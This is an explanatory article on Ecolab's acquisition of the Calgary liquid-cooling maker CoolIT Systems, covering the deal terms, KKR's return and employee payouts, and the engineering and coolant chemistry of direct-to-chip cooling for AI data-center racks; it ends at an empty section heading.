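# Ecolab's $4.75 billion acquisition of CoolIT Systems

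## What did Ecolab buy, and from whom?

CoolIT Systems, a company in Calgary, Alberta, makes liquid-cooling equipment for data centers. On July 2, 2026, Ecolab, an American water-treatment and hygiene company, completed its purchase of CoolIT for about $4.75 billion in cash. The sellers were funds managed by the New York investment firm KKR and a co-investor from Abu Dhabi. They had bought the business three years earlier for a base price of $270 million.

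CoolIT specializes in direct-to-chip liquid cooling, in which liquid flows through a metal plate fixed to the processor and carries its heat away. Older data centers relied on something close to ordinary air conditioning, which struggles to cool the newest AI processors. CoolIT's most important customers are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers, such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon.

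### Ecolab

Ecolab is 103 years old and is based in St. Paul, Minnesota. Many people know it for cleaning products, but its water business brought in half of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Twin Cities Business' *Ecolab Bets Big on Data Centers* (2026). The company had sales of $16.1 billion in 2025. It employs 48,000 people and has customers in more than 170 countries.

Ecolab's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, lists four business segments. This deal concerns Global Water. The others are Global Institutional & Specialty, which covers much of the cleaning and hygiene business; Global Pest Elimination; and Global Life Sciences, whose work includes helping drug makers purify their products.

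Global High-Tech, a smaller business within Global Water, serves chip factories and data centers. Its sales were about $150 million in 2021. When Ecolab (2026) announced that it had completed the CoolIT deal, it put them at nearly $1.5 billion a year. Much of that growth came from acquisitions. In March, Ecolab expected CoolIT to sell about $550 million of equipment over the following 12 months, more than a third of the total.

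The other large purchase was Ovivo Electronics, which Ecolab acquired on December 16, 2025. Ovivo makes systems that produce ultrapure water, which chip factories need in large amounts because even tiny impurities can spoil a chip. Twin Cities Business gives the price as $1.8 billion. Ecolab's accounts show $1.596 billion, after subtracting the cash that came with the business.

Ecolab already worked with chip makers such as TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Its chief executive, Christophe Beck, told Twin Cities Business that chip factories recycle only about 5 percent of their water, and that he wants to raise the share to 95 percent by combining Ovivo's and Ecolab's technology. That goal explains how Beck came to want CoolIT as well. AI needs water to make the chips and to generate much of the electricity, and it increasingly needs liquid to cool the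 processors. Ecolab had a business in the first two. It also treated water for more than 1,000 data centers, but it did not have CoolIT's range of hardware for removing heat directly from the chip.

CoolIT cost about three times as much as Ovivo, and Ecolab bought the two within seven months. But CoolIT is small compared with Ecolab as a whole. Sales of $550 million would equal a little over 3 percent of Ecolab's 2025 revenue. Ecolab judged that adding CoolIT's past results to its own would make no material difference to its accounts, so it left out the combined figures that companies sometimes publish after a takeover. As a result, most of what outsiders know about CoolIT's finances comes from statements by its buyer and seller.

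### CoolIT

CoolIT began in Calgary in 2001. It grew out of an engineer's tinkering in a garage, according to Tully's (2026) Fortune article on the sale, *Some cried. Others were speechless. How frontline workers walked away with checks*. Its first customers were owners of high-end gaming computers, whose processors ran hot enough to justify liquid cooling. The company later moved into cooling for supercomputers and then AI, according to BetaKit's *Ecolab to acquire CoolIT Systems for $4.75 billion USD*. ESG Today's *KKR Impact Fund Earns 15x Investment on Sale of Data Center Cooling* dates CoolIT's turn toward data centers and server manufacturers to 2014.

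CoolIT was a small firm for most of its history. It had 22 employees in 2011, when it hired Kenny Kong, a quality-control analyst whom Tully interviewed. The line that assembles its coolant distribution units, which pump and control the coolant, grew from five workers in 2017 to 120 by 2026. During the pandemic, production fell so far that employees took pay cuts to keep the company going.

On May 1, 2023, KKR signed an agreement to buy CoolIT, and it closed the purchase on June 30, according to *Mubadala Co-Invests With KKR to Acquire CoolIT* (2023), a notice from Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that advised KKR's partner, Mubadala. The base price was $270 million, plus an earnout of up to $35 million that depended on CoolIT's performance after the sale. Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of Abu Dhabi, took about 24.4 percent of the equity at closing and agreed to buy another 1.7 percent from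 KKR once regulators approved.

KKR invested in CoolIT through its second Global Impact fund, which had $2.8 billion according to ImpactAlpha's *With shared ownership, $4.8 billion sale of CoolIT gives workers a cut*. The fund looks for companies whose products also serve a social or environmental purpose. When KKR announced the purchase in 2023, it linked CoolIT to the United Nations goals on clean energy, industry and climate. KKR has since said that it bought early because it believed growth in computing would strain the efficiency of data centers.

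CoolIT then expanded quickly, though accounts differ on some of the figures. Tully reports that hyperscalers' share of its revenue rose from 5 percent to 60 percent in three years, and that total revenue rose by 300 percent, or fourfold. KKR also gives a fourfold increase, but as a projection through 2026, so part of that growth had yet to happen when the sale was agreed. KKR says the workforce doubled, with more than 300 new jobs, while Tully puts the increase at around 50 percent. KKR reports a 25-fold increase in manufacturing capacity for coolant distribution units, and Tully reports a 30-fold increase in manufacturing capacity overall.

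By the time of the sale, CoolIT had about 650 employees and more than 300,000 square feet of manufacturing space. It had factories in Canada, China and Vietnam, and research laboratories in Calgary and Taipei. According to KKR, more than 300 data centers around the world relied on CoolIT's equipment. Its customers included hyperscalers, which neither Ecolab nor KKR named, and colocation operators, which rent out data-center space to other companies. CoolIT also designed custom cooling for Nvidia and AMD, the two chip developers Ecolab named when it announced the deal.

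### From agreement to completion

Ecolab signed the agreement on March 20, 2026, and announced it the same day (Ecolab, 2026). KKR had put CoolIT on the market only that month, according to BetaKit. Ecolab would pay in cash at closing, subject to the usual adjustments, and would borrow the money. It expected to close in the third quarter, once regulators had approved the deal.

Neither the buyer nor the seller named those regulators in its announcement, but Canada's Competition Bureau appears to have been one of them. Its *Changes to the report of concluded merger reviews*, a running register of Canadian merger cases, includes a review of "Ecolab Inc / KKR Frigeo Aggregator LP" that opened on May 4 and ended on May 15. The entry doesn't name CoolIT, but the parties and the dates fit, and *frigeo* is Latin for "I am cold". The Bureau issued an advance ruling certificate, which it does when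 it sees no sufficient grounds to challenge a merger. The 11-day review was short, perhaps because Ecolab mainly sold water treatment, chemicals and service, while CoolIT sold hardware.

Ecolab completed the purchase on July 2 and described the closing as "earlier than expected". In March, it had forecast that the deal would close in the third quarter, and July 2 was the second day of that quarter.

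Bennett Jones, the law firm that advised KKR and CoolIT, describes the sale as one of the largest technology deals involving a Calgary company. The headline of its article, *CoolIT Systems Sold for US$4.75B in Calgary's Largest Ever Tech Deal* (2026), is stronger than that description.

CoolIT keeps its name. KKR said in March that it expected the management team, under chief executive Jason Waxman, to stay and run the business. Ecolab reports CoolIT under Global Water from the third quarter of 2026 and treats it differently in each of three financial measures.

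Adjusted EBITDA is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, and adjusted EPS is profit per share. Both leave out items the company calls one-off. A takeover paid for with debt adds interest payments and amortization, the yearly charge by which a company writes off things it has bought, such as customer relationships and patents. These charges reduce adjusted EPS but not adjusted EBITDA, so CoolIT can raise Ecolab's adjusted EBITDA while lowering its adjusted EPS.

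Ecolab measures organic sales growth at fixed exchange rates and excludes acquired businesses for the first 12 months after purchase. CoolIT's sales therefore count toward Ecolab's total sales from July 2026 but don't affect its organic growth rate until July 2027.

### What the sellers and the employees received

KKR said its return was about 15 times the equity originally invested, including CoolIT's earlier payouts to its owners. KKR had owned the company for three years and two days. That works out to the investment growing to nearly two and a half times its size each year, ignoring when the payouts were made.

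Tully divides the sale price by the $270 million valuation of 2023 and gets a multiple of around 18. Adding the full earnout to the earlier price lowers the multiple to just under 16. Both figures compare what two buyers paid for the whole company, while KKR's multiple of 15 compares what investors got back with what they put in, after such things as debt and the employees' share. KKR did not publish its calculation, so outsiders cannot check it, but the result is broadly consistent with the two prices.

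The split of the proceeds between KKR and Mubadala is also private, and KKR declined to tell BetaKit Mubadala's share. If the stakes agreed in 2023 still held, Mubadala owned about 26 percent of the equity and would have been due roughly that share of whatever remained for the investors. Even so, CoolIT's price alone was far above the $2.8 billion in KKR's entire fund.

CoolIT's employees also had a claim on the money. KKR gives workers at the companies it buys a stake in the business, and it did so at CoolIT when it bought the company in 2023. As Tully explains it, the company sets aside equity for the workforce in a trust, technically as a kind of stock option, and a sale turns it into cash. The workers did not hold shares in individual accounts. Pete Stavros, the KKR executive behind the program, told Tully that workers give up no wages or benefits in exchange.

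On March 25, in a tent in Calgary during a snowstorm, KKR told about 600 employees what the formula would yield. Each payout depended on annual pay and on length of service:

| Year of joining CoolIT | Payout as a multiple of annual pay | Minimum, in Canadian dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 35,000 |
| 2025 | 2.5 | 95,000 |
| 2016 or earlier | 8 | 490,000 |

Those who joined in 2023 were to receive five years' pay. The money was due at closing, and anyone who stays through 2027 gets another half-year's pay. One worker who spoke to ImpactAlpha had started the week before and qualified for a full year's salary. Kong, after 15 years, was in the group due eight years' pay. He had expected nine to 18 months' pay, or two years' at most.

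The average payout was about US$240,000, the highest in KKR's program to date and above the $175,000 that workers at C.H.I. Overhead Doors, an Illinois manufacturer, received in 2022. If that average covers all 650 employees, the workforce received around $156 million, or a little over 3 percent of the sale price. ImpactAlpha says senior managers probably received much more, as they do in most private equity sales, but no figures for them are public.

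KKR credits employee ownership with part of CoolIT's success, and the workers Tully interviewed spoke warmly of it. Ibrahim Ibitoye, who manages the assembly line for coolant distribution units, said it encouraged people to cut waste and propose small improvements. That may well be true, but the effect would be hard to separate from other changes in those three years, when Nvidia began to insist on liquid cooling for its fastest processors and the hyperscalers began to buy it in bulk. A company with the same products and an ordinary pay scheme would also have grown quickly. It is much clearer that the ownership plan changed who shared in the gain.

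## Why do AI chips need liquid cooling, and how does CoolIT's equipment provide it?

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and a cooling system has to carry that heat away as fast as the chip produces it. Air and water both do this by passing over something hot and leaving warmer than they arrived:

heat carried = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Mass flow is the number of kilograms that pass each second. Specific heat is the energy it takes to warm one kilogram by 1°C, about 4.18 kilojoules for water and 1.0 for air.

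If a rack, a cabinet of servers, uses 120 kilowatts (kW) and the fluid cooling it warms by 10°C on its way through, water has to flow at 120 ÷ (4.18 × 10), or about 2.9 kilograms a second. That is 172 liters a minute, roughly a bathtub's worth. Air has to flow at about 12 kilograms, or 10 cubic meters, a second. A rack's front measures about 0.6 by 2.2 meters, so the air would have to blow through it at around 27 kilometers an hour. Letting the air warm by 20°C would halve the flow, but the parts farthest downstream would then sit in hotter air.

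*Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026), a review, puts the thermal capacity of liquids at up to four times that of air, which is a comparison by weight. By volume, water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as air for the same temperature rise, so a small flow of water can replace a much larger flow of air.

Air still cools ordinary servers well. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) puts traditional air-cooled racks at 7 to 10 kW and AI racks at 30 to more than 100 kW. *Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026), a paper on data-center management, says that air cooling is impractical even for a 45 kW rack, because moving about 2.4 cubic meters of air a second takes too much fan energy and space. The 120 kW rack would need four times that airflow.

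AI chips exchange data constantly, and CoolIT's *CHx2000* (2026) explains that this pushes designers to pack them closely together. Nvidia's *Hardware*, a guide to one densely packed rack, describes 72 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) joined by plain copper cables, which carry fast signals only over short distances. Operators could in principle spread the same chips over a dozen racks and keep cooling them with fans, but they would lose the fast connections that make the rack valuable.

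### How much heat the racks produce

That rack, the GB200 NVL72 from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, uses about 120 kW. In *Why NVIDIA Vera Rubin Needs Liquid-Cooled AI Data Centers*, Meghali (2026) gives 40 kW for racks from the previous generation, Hopper. The GB300 NVL72, an updated Blackwell rack, uses 135 kW and can peak at 155 kW, according to Lenovo, which sells a version of it.

Nvidia lists the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at 227 kW at its highest power setting. The server maker Supermicro sizes its cooling for the same figure in *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. Each rack still has 72 GPUs, so the heat per GPU has nearly doubled since the GB200.

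The power rating of the Rubin chip itself is less certain. TechRadar reported up to 1,800 watts. Meghali gives 2,300 watts and says Nvidia raised its target to outpace AMD. That figure comes from a blog post for a company that sells computing services, so it is weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with Nvidia's figure for the rack. Seventy-two GPUs at 2,300 watts would use 166 kW, leaving 61 kW for the other processors, networking and power conversion.

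The announced successor, Kyber, would be much hotter. In 2025 Nvidia showed a mockup of the rack, which would hold its Rubin Ultra chips and use up to 600 kW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025). Nvidia planned to ship it in the second half of 2027. The research firm SemiAnalysis now expects 2028, a delay of more than 12 months, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) attributes the delay to a circuit board in the middle of the rack. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that the company's roadmap was intact, but he did not address the Kyber delay, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026).

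The last column below applies the heat equation to each rack, assuming that water takes all the heat.

| Nvidia rack | Power | Water needed for a 10°C rise |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | about 120 kW | 172 liters a minute |
| GB300 NVL72 | 135 kW | 194 liters a minute |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227 kW | 326 liters a minute |
| Kyber (2025 plan) | up to 600 kW | 861 liters a minute |

Blackwell racks still need some air cooling. Lenovo's product guide for the GB300 lists about 90 percent of the heat as going to liquid and 10 percent to air, while Lenovo's interactive model of the rack gives 118 kW and 18 kW, or about 87 and 13 percent. On either figure, the heat left to air exceeds the entire output of a traditional air-cooled rack. Vera Rubin racks rely less on air. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that their computing trays have no fans, and Nvidia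 also liquid-cools the busbar, the metal strip that distributes power inside the rack.

A whole site doesn't necessarily run at these peaks. Under Nvidia's specifications, a 100-megawatt (MW) site holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kW of site power per GPU. A rack at full power uses 3.2 kW per GPU. The lower figure depends on software that limits power and shares it out. Nvidia still tells operators to size the cooling next to the racks for the highest power setting, and only the facility water loop for a lower one. That advice favors CoolIT because its equipment sits on the rack side.

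### From the chip to the outdoors

The heat first passes from the chip to the cold plate. Neither surface is perfectly flat, and air trapped between them would slow the heat, so manufacturers fill the gap with a thermal interface material, usually a paste, a pad or a soft metal. The heat then spreads through the cold plate and into the coolant in its channels.

Short hoses inside each tray connect the cold plates to the rack manifold, a pair of vertical pipes at the back of the rack. One pipe supplies coolant to every tray and the other collects it. Quick-disconnect couplings seal themselves when a technician pulls a tray out, so the rest of the rack can stay full of liquid. *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026), by the data-center operator Equinix, suggests that Equinix's responsibility should end and its customer's begin at the coupling between the building's hose and the rack manifold.

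The warm coolant returns to the CDU, where it flows along one side of thin metal plates while water from the facility water loop flows along the other. Heat passes through the plates without the liquids mixing, and the facility water carries it to equipment outdoors. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems* describes the common arrangement of chillers and cooling towers. In a suitable climate, dry coolers, which resemble large car radiators, can cool the facility water without evaporating any.

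Facility water can pick up dirt as it passes through long pipes and, in some designs, through towers open to the air. The separate coolant loop is small and sealed, so its operator can keep the liquid clean enough for the cold plates. The drawback is that the heat exchanger between the two loops leaves the coolant a few degrees warmer than the facility water.

Suppose facility water reaches the CDU at 40°C and the coolant leaves the CDU at 45°C, 5°C warmer than that water. Engineers call this difference the approach. Nvidia designed the Vera Rubin rack for coolant at 45°C, which a speaker at the Hot Chips conference noted is hotter than a hot tub. The coolant can still cool the chips because they are hotter, and at a typical flow it warms by about 12°C in the rack and returns at 57°C.

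How much hotter depends on thermal resistance, the number of degrees the chip rises above the coolant for each watt it produces:

chip temperature = coolant temperature + power × thermal resistance

If the thermal resistance were 0.03°C per watt, a round number for illustration, a 1,000-watt chip with coolant at 45°C would run at 45 + 30 = 75°C. An 1,800-watt chip would run at 99°C, and a 2,300-watt chip would reach 114°C, above the 110°C maximum that Ko and colleagues set in their example. An engineer could bring the 2,300-watt chip down to 99°C by supplying coolant at 30°C, which in many places requires a chiller, or by using a cold plate and interface material with about a fifth less resistance. Better cold plates therefore allow the coolant to stay warm as chips grow more powerful.

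Ko and colleagues use the same relation to estimate chip temperatures in a simulated building, but with one resistance per rack instead of per chip. This is good enough for planning a building, but it would not reveal a single badly cooled processor.

### Fine channels and the pressure they cost

Cold-plate designers lower thermal resistance mainly by making the channels finer. Many narrow channels have more wall area in contact with the liquid than a few wide ones do, and they keep all of the liquid close to a wall. In smooth flow through a thin slot, halving the width roughly doubles the rate at which each square centimeter of wall transfers heat to the liquid.

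*Influence of Inlet Splitter Structure on Flow and Heat Transfer Performance* traces the idea to a 1981 experiment. D. B. Tuckerman and colleagues etched channels into silicon wafers, ran water through them, and removed 790 watts per square centimeter while the chip's surface warmed by only 71°C. Ko and colleagues put the heat from current AI chips at up to 106 watts per square centimeter, so water in fine channels could already handle today's average heat in the laboratory. The difficulty has been doing it cheaply, evenly and with a reasonable pump.

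The main drawback of a narrower slot is the extra pressure needed to push liquid through it. Halving the width at the same flow speed roughly quadruples that pressure. Pumping more liquid through a given plate also brings diminishing returns. *Simulation and experimental investigation of liquid-cooling thermal management for high-bandwidth co-packaged optics* found that, for a network switch chip surrounded by optical modules, each increase in flow cooled the chip less than the one before, while the pressure drop rose more and more steeply.

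The layout of the channels also matters. *Experimental and Numerical Study on Various Liquid-Cooled Heat Sinks Including Topology Optimization* measured eight liquid-cooled plates on a test rig. A single long path, in which all the liquid passes through every section in turn, had by far the highest pressure drop. The best plate, whose channels were designed by computer optimization, had a pressure drop a modest 9 percent below that of a simple plate with parallel channels. The trend also changed at flows of only 50 milliliters a minute, and each GPU in the 120 kW rack receives more than 2 liters a minute, so the result may not carry over to AI cold plates.

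Chips heat unevenly, which gives designers another way to save pressure. In *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers*, Liu (2026) used software to generate channel patterns for Nvidia's GB200 superchip, which combines GPUs and a CPU. The program calculated the temperature across the package, extended the channels toward the hot spots and repeated the process. The resulting patterns directed cooling to the high-power areas and suppressed hot spots in a simplified computer model, but Liu's abstract doesn't mention a physical plate.

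When several chips share a coolant supply, the designer also has to balance the flow between them. *Cooling Channel Design Optimization for High Power Multi-Chip Packages* (2026) treats this as a major design problem. More liquid flows where there is less resistance, so a plate with unusually fine channels can get too little coolant if it's beside one with wider channels. This is one reason for a customer to buy the plates, manifold and CDU as a matched set, as CoolIT would like. It's also a reason for chip developers to set detailed specifications, which let customers combine parts from several makers.

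### What the CDU controls

The CDU has to keep all of this within limits while the load changes. GPU use in AI work can swing between 30 and 100 percent within seconds, according to *Cognitive Infrastructure*. The CDU changes its pump speed to adjust flow and pressure, and it holds the coolant's temperature by adjusting how much facility water passes through the heat exchanger. Filters catch particles before they reach the fine channels. *Cognitive Infrastructure* proposes adding software that learns a customer's workload and raises the pump speed about five seconds before an expected surge.

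A CDU usually serves several racks, which share its limited capacity. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) models six racks on one unit, each with its own valve. Once the pumps reach full capacity, opening one rack's valve further takes flow away from the others. Equinix recommends valves that hold flow steady when pressure changes. These reduce unwanted shifts in flow but can't add capacity.

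CoolIT's main product for AI clusters is the CHx2000. Its product page, *CHx2000 CDU*, lists a cooling capacity of 2,000 kW with a 5°C approach. The unit measures 750 by 1,200 millimeters, about the size of one rack, and circulates 2,400 liters of coolant a minute at that capacity. That is 1.2 liters a minute per kilowatt, so by the heat equation the coolant warms by about 12°C.

These are the maker's own ratings, and no independent test of the unit appears to be public, though laboratories such as the Southwest Research Institute in Texas offer such tests. Basic physics allows a partial check. One pump delivers 1,500 liters a minute against 40 pounds per square inch, which takes about 6.9 kW of mechanical power. CoolIT says one pump uses 12.24 kW of electricity at that flow. If both figures describe the same conditions, a little over half of the electricity goes into moving liquid, which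 is plausible for a pump, motor and controls together. The CDU would then use about 1 percent as much power as the computers it cools.

The CHx2000's higher headline capacity is partly due to a larger approach. CoolIT's *CHx1000 CDU* rates the older model at 1,000 kW with an approach of only 3°C. At fixed flows, the heat a heat exchanger transfers is roughly proportional to the approach, so the CHx2000 would manage about 1,200 kW at 3°C, a gain of about 20 percent. The rest of the increase comes from letting the coolant run warmer than the facility water by another 2°C, which chips designed for warm coolant can often tolerate.

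CoolIT says one CHx2000 can cool 12 GB300 racks. At Lenovo's figure of 118 kW of liquid-cooled heat per rack, the 12 racks would send it about 1,400 kW, well within its rating. That rating covers only eight Vera Rubin racks, at 227 kW each. A customer replacing 12 GB300 racks with 12 Vera Rubin racks would need a second CDU or a larger one, such as the 3 MW CHx 3000 that Ecolab introduced in November 2026 (Climate Control News, *Integrated cooling platform*, 2026). Hotter racks can therefore increase CoolIT's sales even if the number of racks stays the same.

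### How CoolIT designs, tests and builds its equipment

CoolIT began work on the CHx2000 after late 2023, when chip makers' plans pointed to much hotter processors and hyperscalers were describing the large clusters they intended to build. It took the unit from concept to first production in ten months and started manufacturing in October 2024. CoolIT announced the unit publicly on April 15, 2025, according to insideHPC's *Liquid Cooling* (2025). Its large customers had probably seen it well before then, since CoolIT had already been building it for six months. In the same program, CoolIT developed a second CDU, the AHx240, which passes heat to the room's air for buildings that have no suitable water supply.

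CoolIT builds and tests new designs in a 13,000-square-foot laboratory in Calgary, according to its *Liquid Lab™*. ServeTheHome's *How Liquid Cooling is Prototyped and Tested in the CoolIT Liquid Lab*, an account of a visit, describes measures to prevent leaks and tests of whether CoolIT's parts work with other companies' servers. Compatibility matters because a rack may combine a chip from Nvidia, a server from Lenovo and cooling from CoolIT.

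For large projects, CoolIT's engineers also design the pipes between CDUs and racks and can have them made in advance, which saves time on site. A controller can coordinate up to 20 CDUs so that a group of racks receives coolant at the same temperature and flow.

The company expanded its plants sharply in 2024. Manufacturing Today (2026) lists a new 113,000-square-foot factory in Calgary and a 37,000-square-foot innovation center. KKR claims a 25-fold increase in capacity, and CoolIT (2025) says the increase took 18 months. The company quotes a capacity of 100 CHx2000 units a week. A year's output at that rate could cool about 10 gigawatts of computing, but CoolIT does not publish how many units it makes.

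CoolIT's *Manufacturing* describes separate production lines for cold-plate loops, rack manifolds and CDUs, with robots doing some of the assembly. Workers check incoming parts and inspect samples during production, and X-ray equipment can reveal poor joints or blocked channels inside components. Every unit gets a leak test and a full functional test at the end of the line. CoolIT's *The World's Liquid Cooling Experts* says the company has shipped more than 5 million cold plates. CoolIT has not published how many leaked or failed, which would be a better measure of quality than the number shipped.

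Liquid-cooling parts make up a small share of the price of an AI rack. Morgan Stanley estimates, according to TechRadar, that the liquid-cooling hardware inside a rack costs $49,860 for a GB300 and about $55,710 for a Vera Rubin. The cost rises by 12 percent, while the rack's power rises by about 68 percent. If the estimate is right, cooling suppliers earn less per kilowatt from the hardware inside the newer rack, though the extra heat may still require more CDUs outside it.

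### Leaks, blockages and stopped pumps

Unlike air cooling, liquid cooling can leak. It puts hundreds of joints close to expensive electronics, and a leak at any of them can damage equipment or shut it down. Nvidia builds leak detection into its GB200 rack, and its management software for the GB300 rack can detect leaks in individual trays.

*Smart IoT-Based Leak Forecasting and Detection for Energy-Efficient Liquid Cooling* (2025) proposes predicting leaks from changes in sensor readings, because the usual trays and moisture sensors respond only once liquid has escaped. The idea is sensible, since a slow leak should cause pressure to fall. But the test used seven days of synthetic data with simulated leaks, so it doesn't show how many real leaks such a system would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

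Blockages, which form when dirt, corrosion or growth in the liquid narrows a channel, are harder to notice. Preventing them depends largely on coolant chemistry, which is Ecolab's specialty. The CHx2000's filters stop particles larger than 25 micrometers, about a third of the width of a human hair. Halving the flow through a rack doubles the coolant's temperature rise, according to the heat equation, and *Cognitive Infrastructure* suggests watching for an unexplained rise as a sign of a clogged manifold. This works for a whole rack, but one half-blocked cold plate among 72 would reduce the rack's total flow by less than 1 percent, so the processor's own temperature sensor is likely to reveal it first.

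A stopped pump leaves very little time. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* describes a rack's temperature with an energy balance that, in words, reads:

heat stored = heat produced − heat lost to room air − heat carried off by coolant

With no flow, the last term falls to zero, and the loss to room air is small. Nearly all the power then goes into warming the hardware:

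degrees per second = power ÷ heat capacity

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates how fast a 25-kilogram computing module that uses 5 kW heats up without cooling. Its temperature rises by 0.4°C a second, so a safety margin of 25°C lasts about a minute. The proposed data center is in space, but the calculation is the same on the ground.

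That minute is an average over the whole module, and the chip itself has less time. Suppose the heat from a 2,300-watt GPU warms only its cold plate and the coolant trapped inside, which together have a heat capacity of about 500 joules per degree, similar to a kilogram or so of copper. The GPU would heat up by 4.6°C a second and use up the same margin in five to six seconds. Processors slow down and then switch off when they overheat, so a pump failure is more likely to interrupt work than to destroy chips. Moving the work to other machines takes too long to protect the hardware, as the orbital paper also concludes.

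Makers of CDUs therefore install spare parts that take over automatically. The CHx2000 has two pumps, and a technician can replace one while the other runs. It also has an ultracapacitor, which stores enough electricity to bridge brief power interruptions. CoolIT claims 99.9999 percent availability, which allows about 32 seconds of downtime a year.

The spare pump may not cover every load, however. If one pump can deliver at most 1,500 liters a minute, it can cool 1,250 kW at the usual flow per kilowatt. If a pump failed in a CDU carrying the full 2,000 kW, the CDU would lose more than a third of its flow, and the coolant's temperature rise would go from 12°C to about 19°C. An operator who wants full protection at full load would need to leave spare capacity in other CDUs. With 12 GB300 racks the shortfall is much smaller, and the racks might run a few degrees hotter until someone replaced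 the pump.

### Immersion and boiling

Immersion cooling puts whole servers in a bath of fluid that doesn't conduct electricity, instead of using cold plates. The fluid reaches every component, so the servers need no fans and release little heat into the room's air. Ko and colleagues find its theoretical efficiency attractive, but say it is held back by its cost and the difficulty of fitting it into existing air-cooled halls. Technicians also have to lift servers out of the fluid to repair them. Direct-to-chip liquid cooling keeps the familiar upright rack, and Ko and colleagues describe it as the industry standard for dense AI systems.

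Two-phase cooling lets the fluid boil, either in a bath or inside a cold plate. Boiling absorbs a lot of heat without raising the fluid's temperature. Boiling a kilogram of water takes about 54 times as much heat as warming it by 10°C. The refrigerants that boil at suitable temperatures absorb less than a tenth as much heat as boiling water does, but still several times as much as the same mass of water absorbs when it warms by 10°C, so the pumps can move much less liquid. According to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026*, two-phase immersion needs almost no pumping power, and the whole site uses only about 1 percent more electricity than the computers alone.

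*Two-Phase Boiling in a Replaceable Embedded Heat Sink* (2025) reports laboratory tests in which boiling coolant removed up to 1,682 watts per square centimeter from a silicon carbide chip, about 16 times the figure that Ko and colleagues give for AI chips. Removing the same heat density without boiling took much higher flow and more pumping power.

Above a certain heat density, boiling produces vapor that covers the surface faster than liquid can return, and the temperature jumps. Ordinary liquid cooling does not have this limit. *Performance Evaluation of Boiling Chamber With Enhanced Boiling and Condensing Surfaces* measured the limit in a sealed chamber cooled by water. The basic version, with water at 40°C, reached it at 113 watts per square centimeter, barely above the heat density of current AI chips. An improved condenser, the surface that turns the vapor back into liquid, raised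 the limit. The safety margin therefore depends heavily on the design, and a customer would have to rely on that margin during sudden surges of work.

Water-based coolant in fine channels can cool chips at today's heat densities, using parts that data center operators already know how to maintain, so two-phase systems are mainly a way to save rather than a necessity. They could become necessary if chips keep getting hotter. CoolIT's experience with cold plates and manufacturing would still be useful, but a CDU built to pump 2,400 liters of warm liquid a minute would need a substantial redesign to handle vapor.

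## What does Ecolab add to CoolIT's equipment?

Ecolab supplies the liquid that runs through CoolIT's machines, sensors that track the liquid's condition, and staff who look after both. It offered all of these before it bought CoolIT, along with a CDU of its own.

### What the coolant is made of

Pure water carries heat very well, but it can corrode metal, and microbes grow in it. Engineers therefore design most direct-to-chip systems around a coolant called PG25, according to StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong*, which summarizes a May 2026 bulletin from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. PG25 is about 25 percent propylene glycol, an ingredient of some antifreezes, and 75 percent water with a small dose of corrosion inhibitors. At that strength, the glycol keeps microbes from multiplying. It also prevents freezing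 down to about −10°C, which protects racks shipped already filled.

Some operators use treated water instead. Dow's *Data Center Cooling* says that water has excellent thermal properties but needs much stricter control of purity. Dow sells PG25, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison. Yaroch and Miller give more detailed guidance in *Guidelines for Using Propylene Glycol-Based Heat Transfer Fluids in Liquid Cooled Racks*, an unfinished draft for the Open Compute Project, through which companies share data center designs. Yaroch works for Dow, but the limits in the draft are specific enough for others to check.

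### How it deteriorates

Heat slowly breaks glycol down into acids. PG25 contains a buffer that neutralizes them, but the buffer gradually runs out. The pH then falls, and the coolant corrodes metal faster. The corrosion inhibitors also get used up. Ecolab's product page *3D TRASAR™ Technology for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling* warns that the breakdown products also feed microbes, which can clog filters and cold plates.

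Dilution makes microbes more likely, because they can grow once glycol falls below about 25 percent. In a 1,000-liter loop holding a 25 percent mixture, just 42 liters of leftover rinsing water will lower the concentration to 24 percent, the lowest level that Yaroch and Miller accept. Adding a biocide is a poor remedy, since biocides can interfere with the corrosion inhibitors.

Corrosion matters long before it eats through a cold plate, because the debris can settle in the channels. Yaroch and Miller allow PG25 to remove copper at a rate of at most 5 micrometers a year in a laboratory test that holds metal samples in salted coolant at 88°C for two weeks. They also limit copper dissolved in the coolant to 2 parts per million, which in a 250-gallon loop is less than 2 grams from all the cold plates together.

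Some of the damage begins during construction. Welding strips stainless steel of its protective oxide film, which the builder has to restore with acid. Otherwise, iron enters the coolant and fouls the cold plates. The ASHRAE bulletin warns that a single untreated part can endanger the whole system. Trapped air can also go unnoticed for weeks, because it leaves the liquid most readily at temperatures that the loop may reach only under heavy load.

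It is much less clear how often any of this stops a working AI rack. WaterTech Online's *ChemTreat produces datacenter cooling white paper* reports that ChemTreat, a rival of Ecolab, reviewed hundreds of data center specifications and found gaps in how builders prepare cooling systems for use. Because the review covered specifications, it doesn't show how often cooling systems break down. Neither Ecolab nor CoolIT appears to have published failure rates, with or without monitoring, so a customer can't calculate how many failures Ecolab's service would prevent.

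### What 3D TRASAR measures

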